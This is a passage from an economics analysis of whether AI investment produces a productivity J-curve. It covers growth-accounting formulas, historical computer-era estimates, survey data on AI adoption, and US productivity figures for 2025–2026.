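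| Reorganization, uncounted | – | $57 | – |
| Official output | $1,000 | $943 | $1,081 |
| Official TFP (before = 100) | 100 | 94.3 | 101.7 |
| True TFP (before = 100) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the build-up year, official productivity falls by 5.7%, although the staff work as well as ever. In the payoff year, the hardware yields $30, the software $34 and the new way of working $17. Statisticians can attribute the first $64 to capital they know about, but they have no record of the input that produced the other $17, so they count it as TFP. Between the two years, official TFP rises by almost 8%, even though true TFP doesn't change.

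The official level of output per hour, however, is correct again by the payoff year, because the insurer really does produce $1,081 that year. Its growth since the build-up year is too high only because the build-up figure was too low. The remaining error is that an ordinary return on an investment looks like an improvement in efficiency.

If the new way of working loses a fifth of its value each year and a normal return is 10%, the extra $17, then $14, then $11 and so on are worth a total of $57 when discounted to the year the insurer did the work, which is the amount statisticians missed at the start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the two errors cancel like this whenever the uncounted investment just earns back its cost.

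### When the error changes sign

Across an economy, some firms are building while others are already benefiting, so the missing output and the missing input occur at the same time. Which is larger depends on how fast investment is growing.

Start with the missing output. If uncounted investment is worth a share *m* of official output and grows at the rate g_I, leaving it out lowers measured output growth by *m* × g_I. Then take the missing input. Everything an economy produces is somebody's income, so adding uncounted output worth *m* also adds *m* to the income of capital. In growth accounting, an input's share of income is its weight. The uncounted assets therefore contributed *m* × g_K to growth, where g_K is the growth rate of their stock, and statisticians have wrongly credited that amount to TFP. Subtracting the second error from the first gives the formula in the paper:

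true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

- I is the quantity of measured investment in the new technology, such as computers, and z is its price, so zI is what firms spend on it.
- Y is official output, so zI/Y is that spending as a share of output.
- λ is what a unit of the technology is worth once it is installed and working, including the uncounted assets that come with it. λ/z − 1 is therefore the value of those assets per dollar of measured investment.
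- g_I and g_K are the growth rates of investment and of the installed capital stock. The formula assumes that uncounted assets grow in step with the counted ones.

The product of the first two factors, *m*, is positive for any technology that needs uncounted investment, so the sign depends only on the last factor. Measured TFP growth is too low while investment grows faster than the stock, correct when the two grow equally fast, and too high once investment grows more slowly.

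Suppose firms own $100 of computers, which lose a fifth of their value each year, and the firms normally buy $25 of new ones a year. If they double their purchases to $50, investment grows by 100% but the stock grows by only 30%. If they buy $50 again the next year, investment doesn't grow while the stock grows by 18%, so the error changes sign even though firms are still buying twice as much as they used to.

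Suppose these purchases equal 2% of output, which is roughly what Goldman's forecast of US AI investment for 2026 amounts to. If each dollar of purchases comes with $0.57 of uncounted reorganization, *m* is 1.14%. Measured TFP growth is then 0.8 percentage points too low in the first year and 0.2 points too high in the second.

The understatement lasts as long as investment grows faster than the stock, which depends on how long firms keep raising their spending. The formula does not specify a number of years. Peng's eight-year lag comes from her data on ICT, so the model gives no independent reason to expect the same lag for AI.

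### Fifty years of computers

To apply the formula, Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed a value for λ/z, which they estimated from companies' stock market values. If an extra dollar of some kind of capital goes with more than a dollar of extra market value, the excess may be the value of uncounted assets. Among listed US companies, a dollar of ordinary assets went with almost exactly a dollar of market value, while a dollar of research and development (R&D) went with $1.85 to $2.98, depending on what else the researchers controlled for.

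Even so, R&D hardly distorts measured TFP. Firms have invested in it steadily for decades, so investment and the stock grow about equally fast, and the last factor in the formula is close to zero. A technology can therefore need a lot of uncounted investment without producing a J-curve.

Computers were different because spending on them accelerated. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level once they counted the intangibles tied to hardware and software. They had put the gap at 22% in their 2018 draft. The 15.9% gap built up over about half a century, an average of roughly 0.3 percentage points a year.

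Most of the gap comes from software. Syverson (2022), in a talk also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, put the gap in 2016 at 12.4% for software and 3.7% for hardware. Firms had slowed their hardware purchases by then, and the hardware error had begun to reverse. It was less clear that the software dip had ended, more than 20 years after it began.

The timing of these errors makes it hard to use them to explain the computer's 15-year delay. The 2018 draft compares average TFP growth, in percent a year, before and after the 2004 slowdown.

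| | Official | With intangibles | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63 | 2.53 | 0.90 |
| 2005–17 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Official growth during the boom, shown in the first row, is too low, and by twice as much as in the slow years that followed. It would be too high if the boom had been the payoff phase of an accounting J-curve. The computer boom came when firms were investing heavily in new systems and statisticians were missing the most investment. Before the 1990s, the official and adjusted figures barely differ, so uncounted investment can't explain what Solow saw in 1987 either.

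It also doesn't explain why growth slowed after 2004, because adding the intangibles makes the slowdown bigger, 1.68 points instead of 1.23. Syverson pointed out that a measurement error can explain a slowdown only if it changes at the right time and in the right direction.

The computer-era delay that Peng uses must therefore have been mostly real, at least at the national level. The accounting error is still relevant to AI because it lowers measured productivity growth. But measured productivity can grow quickly even when the error is large, as it did in the late 1990s.

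### $1.70 or $11

The 15.9% also depends on the assumption that each dollar of hardware or software went with $10 of market value. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson lacked company-level data on computers, so they based this ratio on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, which found about $12. Subtracting the dollar spent on the computer from that $12 leaves $11 of intangibles, more than six times Peng's $1.70. The 2002 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $4, but even the bottom of its 95% range implies about $3 of intangibles.

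Some of the gap arises because Peng measured spending, while Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang measured how much more investors will pay for a company that has more computers. In theory the answers should be similar, since a firm would keep building an asset until the last dollar spent on it added only a dollar of value. In practice, stock prices also reflect factors other than what companies spent in order to use computers. Well-managed companies may buy more computers and be worth more for other reasons, and investors may be too optimistic about technology. Peng's count can also easily leave out real costs, such as the hours managers spend arguing about a new system, and she gives $1.70 as a minimum.

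The two ratios also differ because Peng's compares annual spending on intangibles and hardware, while the 2002 ratio compares their accumulated stocks, and computers wear out faster than most ways of working. Suppose a firm spends $1 a year on hardware that loses 25% of its value annually, and $1.70 on intangibles that lose 10%. It will eventually own $4 of hardware and $17 of intangibles, or $4.25 of intangibles per dollar of hardware. The 10% is only a guess, but on these assumptions Peng's spending ratio would be compatible with the lower part of the 2002 range.

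That would be a problem for the 15.9%, because the formula applies the ratio to each year's investment. The error is proportional to λ/z − 1, which is 9 if a dollar of computers goes with $10 of market value. Replacing the 9 with 1.7 reduces the 15.9% to about 3%. Official statistics already count the software in Peng's $1.70, and leaving it out reduces the estimate further, so the estimate's direction is more credible than its size.

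For AI, the higher ratios give implausible results. In 2022, Syverson applied a ratio of $5 of intangibles per dollar of AI investment to Australia, which was then investing about A$1.9 billion a year. This put true GDP 0.4% above the official figure, which he considered plausible. The same ratio applied to nearly $600 billion of US investment gives about $3 trillion of unmeasured output, a tenth of GDP. A ratio of $11 would give more than a fifth. Companies can't be devoting that much of their work to AI without anyone noticing. Either AI hardware needs far less complementary investment per dollar than those estimates for computers suggest, or most of that investment has yet to happen.

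### Factories that really produced less

The effects described so far involve output that exists but isn't counted. Kristina McElheran, an economist at the University of Toronto, and three co-authors, including Brynjolfsson, found evidence that firms adopting AI also lose output.

For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory survey of factories. Plant managers reported whether they used AI in 2021 in six functions, such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and which AI technologies they had, such as machine vision. The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index and compared it with the plant's productivity. They also used a second dataset, covering about 55,000 manufacturing firms, to follow changes within the same firm between 2012 and 2017. The AI they studied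 predated chatbots and made predictions from data, and few factories used it. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of plants with any AI in 2021 at 22.8%.

Plants that used more AI were less productive. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after the researchers controlled for its size, age, other digital technology and many other factors. The 2026 paper also found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, which suggests that the gap did not arise because weak plants were keener to try it.

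To better estimate the causal effect of AI adoption, McElheran and colleagues also used an instrumental variable, a statistical method that isolates adoption driven by something other than a plant's expected gains. Their instrument was based on whether a lack of AI expertise kept a plant from adopting, and it gave a productivity loss of about 44%. This estimate applies only to plants that adopted because a lack of expertise didn't stop them, and the researchers don't consider it typical of well-prepared firms. A loss that large would put many factories out of business, so the 1.33% figure is a better guide to the average plant. The 44% is mainly a sign that unprepared plants did much worse.

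Several findings point to real disruption. Plants using AI held more half-finished goods, which suggests that the steps of production no longer fitted together smoothly. An accounting error alone would not explain that buildup. These plants also bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants accounted for much of the productivity loss, and about half of their loss was associated with dropping management practices that had served them well, such as regular reviews of performance targets.

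Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, cites this research as a sign that investment in AI may be masking productivity gains. McElheran and colleagues emphasize disruption more than uncounted investment, but the two can overlap. A month of chaos that teaches a plant how to run its new line reduces output, but it also produces knowledge that will be useful for years. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson include such losses in λ, and stock prices can't separate them from spending on training courses or consultants. If the plant learns nothing, however, it has built no asset, and the lost output won't lead to later gains.

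Firms that adopted early grew faster afterwards. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with roughly 2% higher growth in output per hour from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% employment growth over four years in which manufacturing as a whole lost 1.5% of its jobs. These results cover only businesses that survived, so they make adoption look better than it was for the average adopter. The surveys also didn't record when each plant began to use AI, so the length of the dip is unknown. The study therefore supports the shape of Peng's curve in one sector but can't confirm her figure of eight years.

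Losses like these were also too small to affect national figures, because manufacturing is only about a tenth of the US economy and most plants used no AI. Generative AI is spreading through offices, where a comparable disruption would be harder to see because there are no half-finished goods to count.

### How to tell a J-curve from a failure

One weakness of the J-curve as a theory of AI is that its supporters can attribute flat productivity to continued investment, when productivity would also be flat if the technology did little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged this alternative in 2018, citing Robert Gordon for the view that the promise of new technology was unfounded.

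The best reply from the J-curve's defenders is that economists can look for evidence of uncounted investment without waiting for productivity to rise. The paper proposes that a technology doesn't qualify as general-purpose, at least not yet, if investment in it doesn't bring sizable intangible investment too. Flat productivity with little spending on training and reorganization would then count against the J-curve.

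Bijnens, Konings and Putseys measure such spending in *Unveiling the J-curve*. They used records of transactions between Belgian businesses to work out what each firm spent on software, R&D, design, training and organization. Accountants usually book these purchases as running costs, so a firm that hires consultants to redesign its warehouse appears to use more inputs for the same output, and its measured TFP falls. When Bijnens and colleagues treated the purchases as investment, they found a J-curve at the firm level and returns well above those on ordinary labor and capital. Peng's measure for AI, the share of pay going to people who reorganize work, follows the same principle.

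The size of this spending also limits how much of a productivity shortfall the J-curve can explain. According to Zhao, the Atlanta Fed survey implies roughly $280 billion of AI-related intangible spending in 2026. That is a little under 1% of US GDP. Even if official statistics missed all of it, and there had been none in 2022, output would now be at most about 0.9% higher than reported, or roughly 0.2 percentage points of growth a year over four years. If AI's supporters expected productivity growth to rise by a full percentage point and it did not rise, uncounted investment could explain only about a fifth of the shortfall. The rest would have to come from real disruption, slow adoption or a technology that does less than they expected.

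But spending measures effort, some of which is wasted. According to Semafor, the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were using the company's in-house AI agent for unnecessary tasks to raise their usage scores. Those hours may look like investment in AI, but they build nothing. Using stock prices to separate good investments from bad ones may work reasonably well for an established technology, but for AI it makes the argument circular, since share prices are high partly because investors already expect large productivity gains. If those investors are wrong, the method would count a bubble in share prices as intangible capital.

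We can tell only from later output whether the hidden assets are worth anything. If the J-curve explanation is right, productivity growth should pick up first in the firms and industries that spent most on reorganizing work. It should also rise further above its past rate there than in those that bought the same AI tools and changed little. If those that invested heavily in reorganizing in 2024 and 2025 still show no such gain by the mid-2030s, after the 8 to 12 years that ICT took, it would no longer be reasonable to say that they are still in the dip.

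## How fast firms are adopting AI and reorganizing work

Computers raised national productivity growth only after they had spread widely, become much cheaper, and led many firms to reorganize their work around them. People have adopted AI faster than they adopted the PC, and the price of a given capability has also fallen faster. It is much less clear that firms are reorganizing their work any sooner.

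### Many users, few hours

Since August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed about 5,000 working-age Americans every quarter on their use of generative AI. FRED's data series based on the survey, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, shows that 33.3% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in the third quarter of 2024, 40.7% in the last quarter of 2025 and 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

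The 41% comes from the November 2025 survey, three years after ChatGPT's launch. Three years after the IBM PC's 1981 launch, about 25% of workers used a computer at work, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Offices had computers before the IBM PC, so some of that 25% may not be due to it.

AI's lead over the PC is wider among all adults, counting use at home. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) puts PC use at 20% three years after launch and about 40% after 12 years. By May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, 62% of adults used generative AI, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

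Counting users overstates AI adoption, though, because anyone can try a chatbot for free. The share of their work that people do with AI matters more.

FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of workers in the second quarter of 2026 had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but that it assisted only 6.3% of all work hours. That share of hours was up from 4.1% in late 2024 and 5.7% in mid-2025. If users work average hours, AI assists about 16% of their working time, or a little over six hours of a 40-hour week. Gallup found in August 2026 that 16% of US employees used AI daily.

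Workers estimate that AI saves them 2.2% of all work hours, up from 1.6% in the third quarter of 2024. If firms had turned every saved hour into output, the increase would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The Economist made a similar calculation in February 2026, in an article carried by Mint, and got 0.25 to 0.5 points, which it considered almost certainly too high. Some people use the time they save to work less hard, and others spend it fixing poor AI output.

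Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in the working paper *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call AI adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those AI regularly helped with. In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks have an adoption rate above 50%, and none has a rate above 70%. Even in the occupations with the most users, people use AI for different parts of the job.

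People will probably use AI for more of their work over time. Those who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. They may have learned where it helps, or keener people may have started earlier and used it more from the beginning. Workers whose jobs lend themselves to AI also use it more outside work, which fits the learning explanation better.

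### Half of which businesses?

AI's productivity gains should appear once about half of US businesses have adopted it, according to a rule that Goldman Sachs economists drew from the electric motor and the PC in 2023. The economists expected AI to start having a meaningful effect on the US economy between 2025 and 2030, based on surveys of chief executives. Estimates differ on whether half of businesses have now adopted AI.

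The Census Bureau asks a large, representative sample of businesses with employees whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, collects the results. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks them down by company size and explains two changes to the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about AI used in any business function, so older figures are not comparable with newer ones. In October 2026, after an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The new name seems to have confused few people, since the share reporting AI use was 24.6% just before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two surveys.

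Ramp, a financial technology company, measures AI adoption by what its business customers pay for. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that this measure misses free tools and AI features inside other software. It also counts a firm that bought one subscription and forgot about it. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the latest reading, from a sample of more than 85,000 businesses.

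For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries about AI use at their firms. The Japanese trade publication @IT reports the US figure in *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026).

| Who counts as an adopter | Share | When |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees that used AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% | To November 1, 2026 |
| The same, with 250 or more employees | 40.7% | Average of six surveys to October 4, 2026 |
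| US workers who use generative AI for their job | 45.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Ramp's US customers that paid for AI that month | 55.9% | September 2026 |
| US firms whose executives report some use of AI | 78% | Around the end of 2025 |

The survey results differ less than they appear to in the table. Most American businesses are tiny, and the Census Bureau's headline figure gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 30,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports, from the Bureau's data for the winter of 2025–26, that 18% of businesses used AI and that those businesses accounted for 32% of employment. If the ratio between the two figures has stayed the same, businesses that use AI now account for about 44% of employment, close to the share of workers who say they use it.

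Adoption is also speeding up. The Census figure rose by 2.2 points in the 24 weeks to early May 2026 and by 5.1 points in the next 22, from 19.5% to 24.6%. It would reach 50% in late 2028 at the more recent pace, or in late 2029 at the average pace since November 2025. Firms have adopted AI faster than they planned. In spring 2026 they expected about 22% to be using it by the fall. A year earlier, adoption had kept up with their plans, according to a note from the Federal Reserve (2026).

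Goldman's rule therefore puts the start of the productivity gains anywhere between now and 2029. The rule fits the PC rather well. The St. Louis Fed puts PC adoption at about 40% of adults after 12 years and 66% after 20, and a straight line between those figures passes half in about 1996, when productivity growth was picking up. Electricity passed half of factory power by 1919, just before the surge of the 1920s. But the PC figures measure adults and the electricity figure measures horsepower, so neither gives the share of businesses using the technology.

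A bigger problem is that the rule would give too early a date if AI spreads much faster than the PC did. The PC took about 15 years to reach half of adults, so its early users had plenty of time to change how they worked. If AI gets there in four to seven years, the typical user will have had it for only a year or two, and half of firms would have AI before many had reorganized around it.

How firms use AI so far supports this doubt. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the businesses using AI used it in only one to three business functions, most often in sales and marketing and least often in distribution, production and sourcing. Two-thirds used it only to help staff with tasks they already did. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted responded, so these shares could be off if AI users were more or less willing to answer than other businesses. The sample was large, however, at about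 117,000.

Goldman Sachs found a similar gap in August 2026 among 2,473 alumni of its training program for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that use rose from 56% in 2024 to 86%, but only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most, so the 86% probably overstates use among small businesses in general, and full integration is probably even rarer than 15%.

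Some obstacles to adopting AI have little to do with what it can do. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants handle a lot of text, and one common forecast based on their tasks puts the share using AI at 61%. The actual share is 16.8%, probably because they work with confidential records and mistakes can have serious consequences.

### Cheaper AI, dearer memory

Expensive components are less of an obstacle for AI than they were for the computer in the 1980s. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. If developers passed on the whole gain, the price of a given capability would fall by two-thirds a year, even if chips didn't improve.

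After three years at that rate, $100 worth of AI work would cost about $4. Jorgenson and Stiroh found that computer prices fell 15% a year in the early 1990s and 28% a year later in the decade. After three years, $100 worth of computing would cost $61 at the first rate and $37 at the second.

Efficiency gains may not lower the price of using a model, however, because that price also covers chips, memory and the developer's profit margin, and some of these rose in 2026. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and software have become more expensive, enough to raise headline inflation. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) describe fast memory as a growing constraint on larger models. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of memory chip. As Peng noted, some US developers have also raised the list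 prices of their leading models.

These increases slow the fall in the price of a fixed task but are unlikely to reverse it. The other costs of running a model would have to triple within a year to cancel a threefold gain in efficiency.

List prices are a poor guide to what a task costs, because a better model may need fewer tokens. Suppose one model charges $2 per million tokens and uses three million on a task, while a newer one charges $4 and uses one million. The list price has doubled, but the task now costs $4 instead of $6. A company's total bill can still go up, since the company will give the newer model longer and harder jobs.

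AI is well ahead of the computer on price at the same age. But besides paying for tokens, firms face the fixed cost of connecting AI to their own systems so that it can handle a whole workflow. Soto and colleagues describe this cost as often high and very hard to measure. Nothing suggests that it has been falling by two-thirds a year.

### What firms spend on changing work

Two estimates give an idea of how much firms are spending on that kind of adjustment. In May 2026, Goldman's economists put AI hardware spending at about $360 billion, the associated labor cost at $153 billion and executives' time at $40 billion. The last two total $193 billion, or 54 cents per dollar of hardware. The other estimate, from the Atlanta Fed survey, is about $280 billion of intangible spending in 2026.

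Peng's figure for ICT was at least $1.70 of intangibles per dollar of hardware. The ratio for AI depends on the hardware figure used.

| Intangible spending | Hardware spending | Intangibles per dollar of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| $193 billion, labor and executive time only | $360 billion, Goldman's May estimate | $0.54 |
| $280 billion, Atlanta Fed survey | $360 billion, Goldman's May estimate | $0.78 |
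| $280 billion, Atlanta Fed survey | $600 billion, Goldman's forecast of US AI investment in 2026 | $0.47 |
| $280 billion, Atlanta Fed survey | $700 billion, Semafor's figure for data centers and other infrastructure in 2026 | $0.40 |

Every ratio is less than half of $1.70, but none measures exactly the same thing as Peng's. The first leaves out purchased software, which makes up much of her $1.70. With software included, Semafor's account of Goldman's May estimates implies a ratio of about $1.

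If the $193 billion went entirely into changing how people work, AI's 54 cents would almost match the roughly 57 cents that Peng attributes to reorganization for ICT. But some of that labor probably went into writing software and cleaning up data, so the true figure for reorganization is likely lower.

The hardware figures are too broad for this purpose. Much of today's AI hardware trains new models or serves consumers and foreign customers, and US firms have no reason to reorganize around those machines. If only half of the $600 billion went to hardware that American businesses use, the Atlanta Fed figure would give 93 cents per dollar instead of 47.

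Timing also distorts the comparison. A data center a company pays for in 2026 may not serve customers until 2027 or later, and the customers will change their workflows after that. While hardware spending is growing this fast, intangible spending will look low even if it eventually catches up. Peng's $1.70 also covers the whole ICT era. Because most of the reorganizing came late in that era, the ratio four years after the PC's launch may well have been under $1.70 too.

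The estimates suggest that spending on intangibles has fallen behind spending on AI hardware and that firms probably still have a lot of reorganizing to pay for. This is a narrower conclusion than Lichtenberg's, because the estimates can't show that firms are reorganizing more slowly than they did in 1985. Peng's payroll measure is better suited to comparing the pace of reorganization, though its result depends on the years compared.

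### Are workers holding AI back?

Lichtenberg's suggestion that employee resistance could lengthen the wait for productivity gains rests mainly on two surveys from April 2026, both by companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, surveyed 2,400 knowledge workers with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Of these, 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, including 44% of those in Generation Z, the youngest workers. WalkMe, which sells software that guides employees through other programs, surveyed executives and employees in 14 countries. More than 54% of the workers said they had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand.

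Both companies benefit if employers believe that buying AI is not enough and that they need help getting people to use it. This gives the companies a reason to choose dramatic wording, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. "Sabotage" could cover anything from feeding a system false data to ignoring it. Of those who reported sabotage, 30%, or about 9% of everyone surveyed, said they didn't want AI to take their job.

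The 54% is even harder to interpret. It would include someone who used AI for a hundred tasks in a month and did one by hand. It would also include a programmer who has learned that a tool gets a certain kind of job wrong and is more productive bypassing it for that job.

The share of young respondents counted as saboteurs rose from 41% to 44% in a year. If Generation Z made up a quarter of the sample in both years, the standard error of that change is about 3 percentage points, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

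The Federal Reserve, which does not sell AI tools, got milder results than Writer in its household survey of October 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one in four workers used generative AI on the job, and that 81% of those users said it saved them time. Users were more likely to expect AI to help their careers than to fear that it would replace them. These findings can't be compared directly with Writer's, because the results for users exclude people who refuse to use AI.

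Lichtenberg also cites The Economist as reporting that AI use had dipped as enthusiasm faded. In late 2025 the magazine did describe use as falling or flat, in *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, carried by Mint. Employment-weighted use in the Census survey, which then used a narrower question, had slipped by one percentage point to 11%. Use has since risen in both the Census survey and the tracker by Bick, Blandin and Deming. Any resistance from workers has not stopped AI from spreading, though it may be limiting what firms gain from it.

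Employees also feared and avoided computers in the 1980s, and the eight-year lag in Peng's industry panel already includes any delay this caused. Lichtenberg would need evidence that resistance to AI is more widespread or stronger than resistance to computers was to show that it will lengthen the delay. Otherwise, adding time for it counts the same obstacle twice. Neither survey has a figure from the 1980s for comparison.

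## What the productivity data of 2025 and 2026 show

US productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than in the 2010s. But the speedup began before many firms used generative AI, and studies of industries and companies have so far traced little of it to AI.

### Output per hour since 2019

US nonfarm business productivity grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the latest official figure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That matches the average since 1947 and is 0.6 percentage points above the average for 2007–19. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, with output up 3.7% and hours worked up 0.1%. With the third-quarter figures, the Bureau also raised its estimate of second-quarter growth from 1.4% to 2.1%.

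Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, so output per hour is now nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the 1.5% annual rate of 2007–19. The 0.7-point increase in annual growth could still be due to chance. If growth varies from year to year as much as it did in 2006–18, an average over nearly seven years has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the increase is about 1.7 times that.

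The pandemic makes the first part of this period hard to interpret. Firms laid off younger and less educated workers first, which raised average output per hour in 2020 without making anyone more productive, and the effect reversed when those workers returned. In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), Syverson therefore looks at productivity growth from mid-2022 on, after the distortion had passed. That growth has also averaged about 2.2% a year.

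The Bureau of Labor Statistics has sources-of-growth figures up to 2025. Those below are for private nonfarm business, in percent a year.

| | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| TFP | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Capital per hour | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Productivity growth rose by 0.7 percentage points after 2019. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for 0.4 points of that rise, and capital deepening accounts for nearly 0.2 more if capital's share of income is 0.4.

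The 2025 column shows no sign of an AI surge. TFP growth fell by almost half that year. The total capital stock grew 2.7%, about as fast as in the previous three years, even though spending on data centers was rising sharply. The capital figure is preliminary, however. The Bureau calculated it from six broad asset types instead of the usual 90, so it could miss a shift toward AI servers, which count for more in growth accounting than buildings of the same value.

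### The argument over 2025

Brynjolfsson based his estimate that productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025 on the downward revision of that year's job growth and a forecast that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. A few days later, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) published its own figure for that quarter, 1.4%.

The lower rate means that output in that quarter was about 0.6% below what he had assumed. This reduces his estimate by about 0.6 points if he was comparing the fourth quarter of 2025 with that of 2024, but by only 0.14 points if he was comparing whole years, because the other three quarters stay the same. FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) gives the official figures for nonfarm business as 2.5% from fourth quarter to fourth quarter and 2.1% for the whole year. Both are below 2.7%, the first only slightly.

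Brynjolfsson was right that fewer jobs meant higher productivity. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025. It left output unchanged, so its productivity estimates rose, and average growth since 2019 went from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The estimate for 2024 is also higher than it was at first. Marketplace (2025) reported growth of 2.7% in March 2025, and a year later the Bureau reported 3.0%, though for a slightly narrower sector.

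Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used a longer average, which depends less on any one revision. He found that productivity grew 2.2% a year over the six years from the start of 2020, faster than was typical in the 2010s. In 2025 it grew at about its average rate since 2019, and more slowly than in 2024. If AI's harvest phase began in 2025, it did not make that year's growth stand out, although growth varies so much from year to year that a small effect could easily be hidden.

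### A high-growth period?

In May 2026, San Francisco Fed economists Abdelrahman and Foerster applied their statistical model to the latest data. They found a 57% probability of a high-growth period at the end of 2025 using labor productivity, but only 21% using total factor productivity (TFP).

Total factor productivity (TFP), adjusted for how hard firms are working their people and machines, has grown more slowly than output per hour since 2022. This suggests that much of the recent gain in output per hour came from giving workers more equipment and software. Growth from this source lasts only as long as firms keep raising capital per hour worked.

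The same series grew even more slowly in the year to the first quarter of 2026, by just 0.07%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which doesn't correct for how hard firms run their existing capacity, grew by 0.8% in 2025. The periods don't match exactly, but the gap suggests that part of the growth came from running that capacity harder, which firms can't do indefinitely. The productivity J-curve explains little of the weakness, since counting firms' intangible spending on AI would add only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

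Labor productivity also pulled ahead of TFP early in the computer boom, from around mid-1996. With data ending in 1997, the model's result was inconclusive and, as today, was more optimistic for labor productivity than for TFP. A low probability from TFP is therefore compatible with the early stage of a boom.

Abdelrahman and Foerster compare the present with one episode, which they chose because a boom followed. They do not examine how often labor productivity has run ahead of TFP and then fallen back, so the resemblance does not show that another boom is coming.

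### What else could have raised productivity

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that the pickup mostly predates generative AI and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. But they think large and lasting effects are likely.

A rough calculation supports them for the early years. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) puts the share of businesses using AI in 2023 at 4.4%. If those businesses also employed 4.4% of workers, they would have had to raise their output per hour by about 16% to lift the national figure by 0.7% in a year. If their share of workers was nearly twice their share of businesses, as it was for AI users in the winter of 2025–26, they would still have needed a gain of 9%. By late 2026, businesses using AI accounted for about 44% of employment, on a broader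 definition of use, and a gain of 1.6% a year would have been enough. AI could therefore be helping to sustain a pickup that it did not start, and Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the pickup lasts.

He names another possible cause, the wave of job changes and business formation during the pandemic, which matches the start of the acceleration better than AI does. People who change jobs often move to firms that make better use of their skills, and new businesses can take customers from less efficient ones.

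The economy grew by about 2.5% a year over the three years to early 2026, while employment growth slowed almost to zero. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* considers the role of lower immigration. Fewer immigrant workers means fewer hours worked, but output per hour could rise or fall, depending on whether the missing workers would have produced less or more than average.

Immigration may also distort the figures. Many employers include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they report to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but omit them from state unemployment insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. The Bureau later uses those records to correct the headcounts. If the correction removes people who are still working, hours will look too low and productivity too high. If the Bureau wrongly removed an additional 0.5% of hours over two years, it would overstate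 productivity growth by 0.25 percentage points a year. Nobody has shown that this happened, but such an error would affect the same job revisions that Brynjolfsson relied on.

### Have the likeliest industries sped up?

Peng proposed looking for AI's effect in information, professional services, insurance and finance, and counting it only if those industries beat their own past trends. Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller, at the Kansas City Fed, found that productivity grew faster between late 2023 and mid-2025 in industries where more firms used AI. Each additional 10 percentage points of adoption went with about 2 percentage points more growth a year, and adoption accounted for 19% of the variation in growth between industries.

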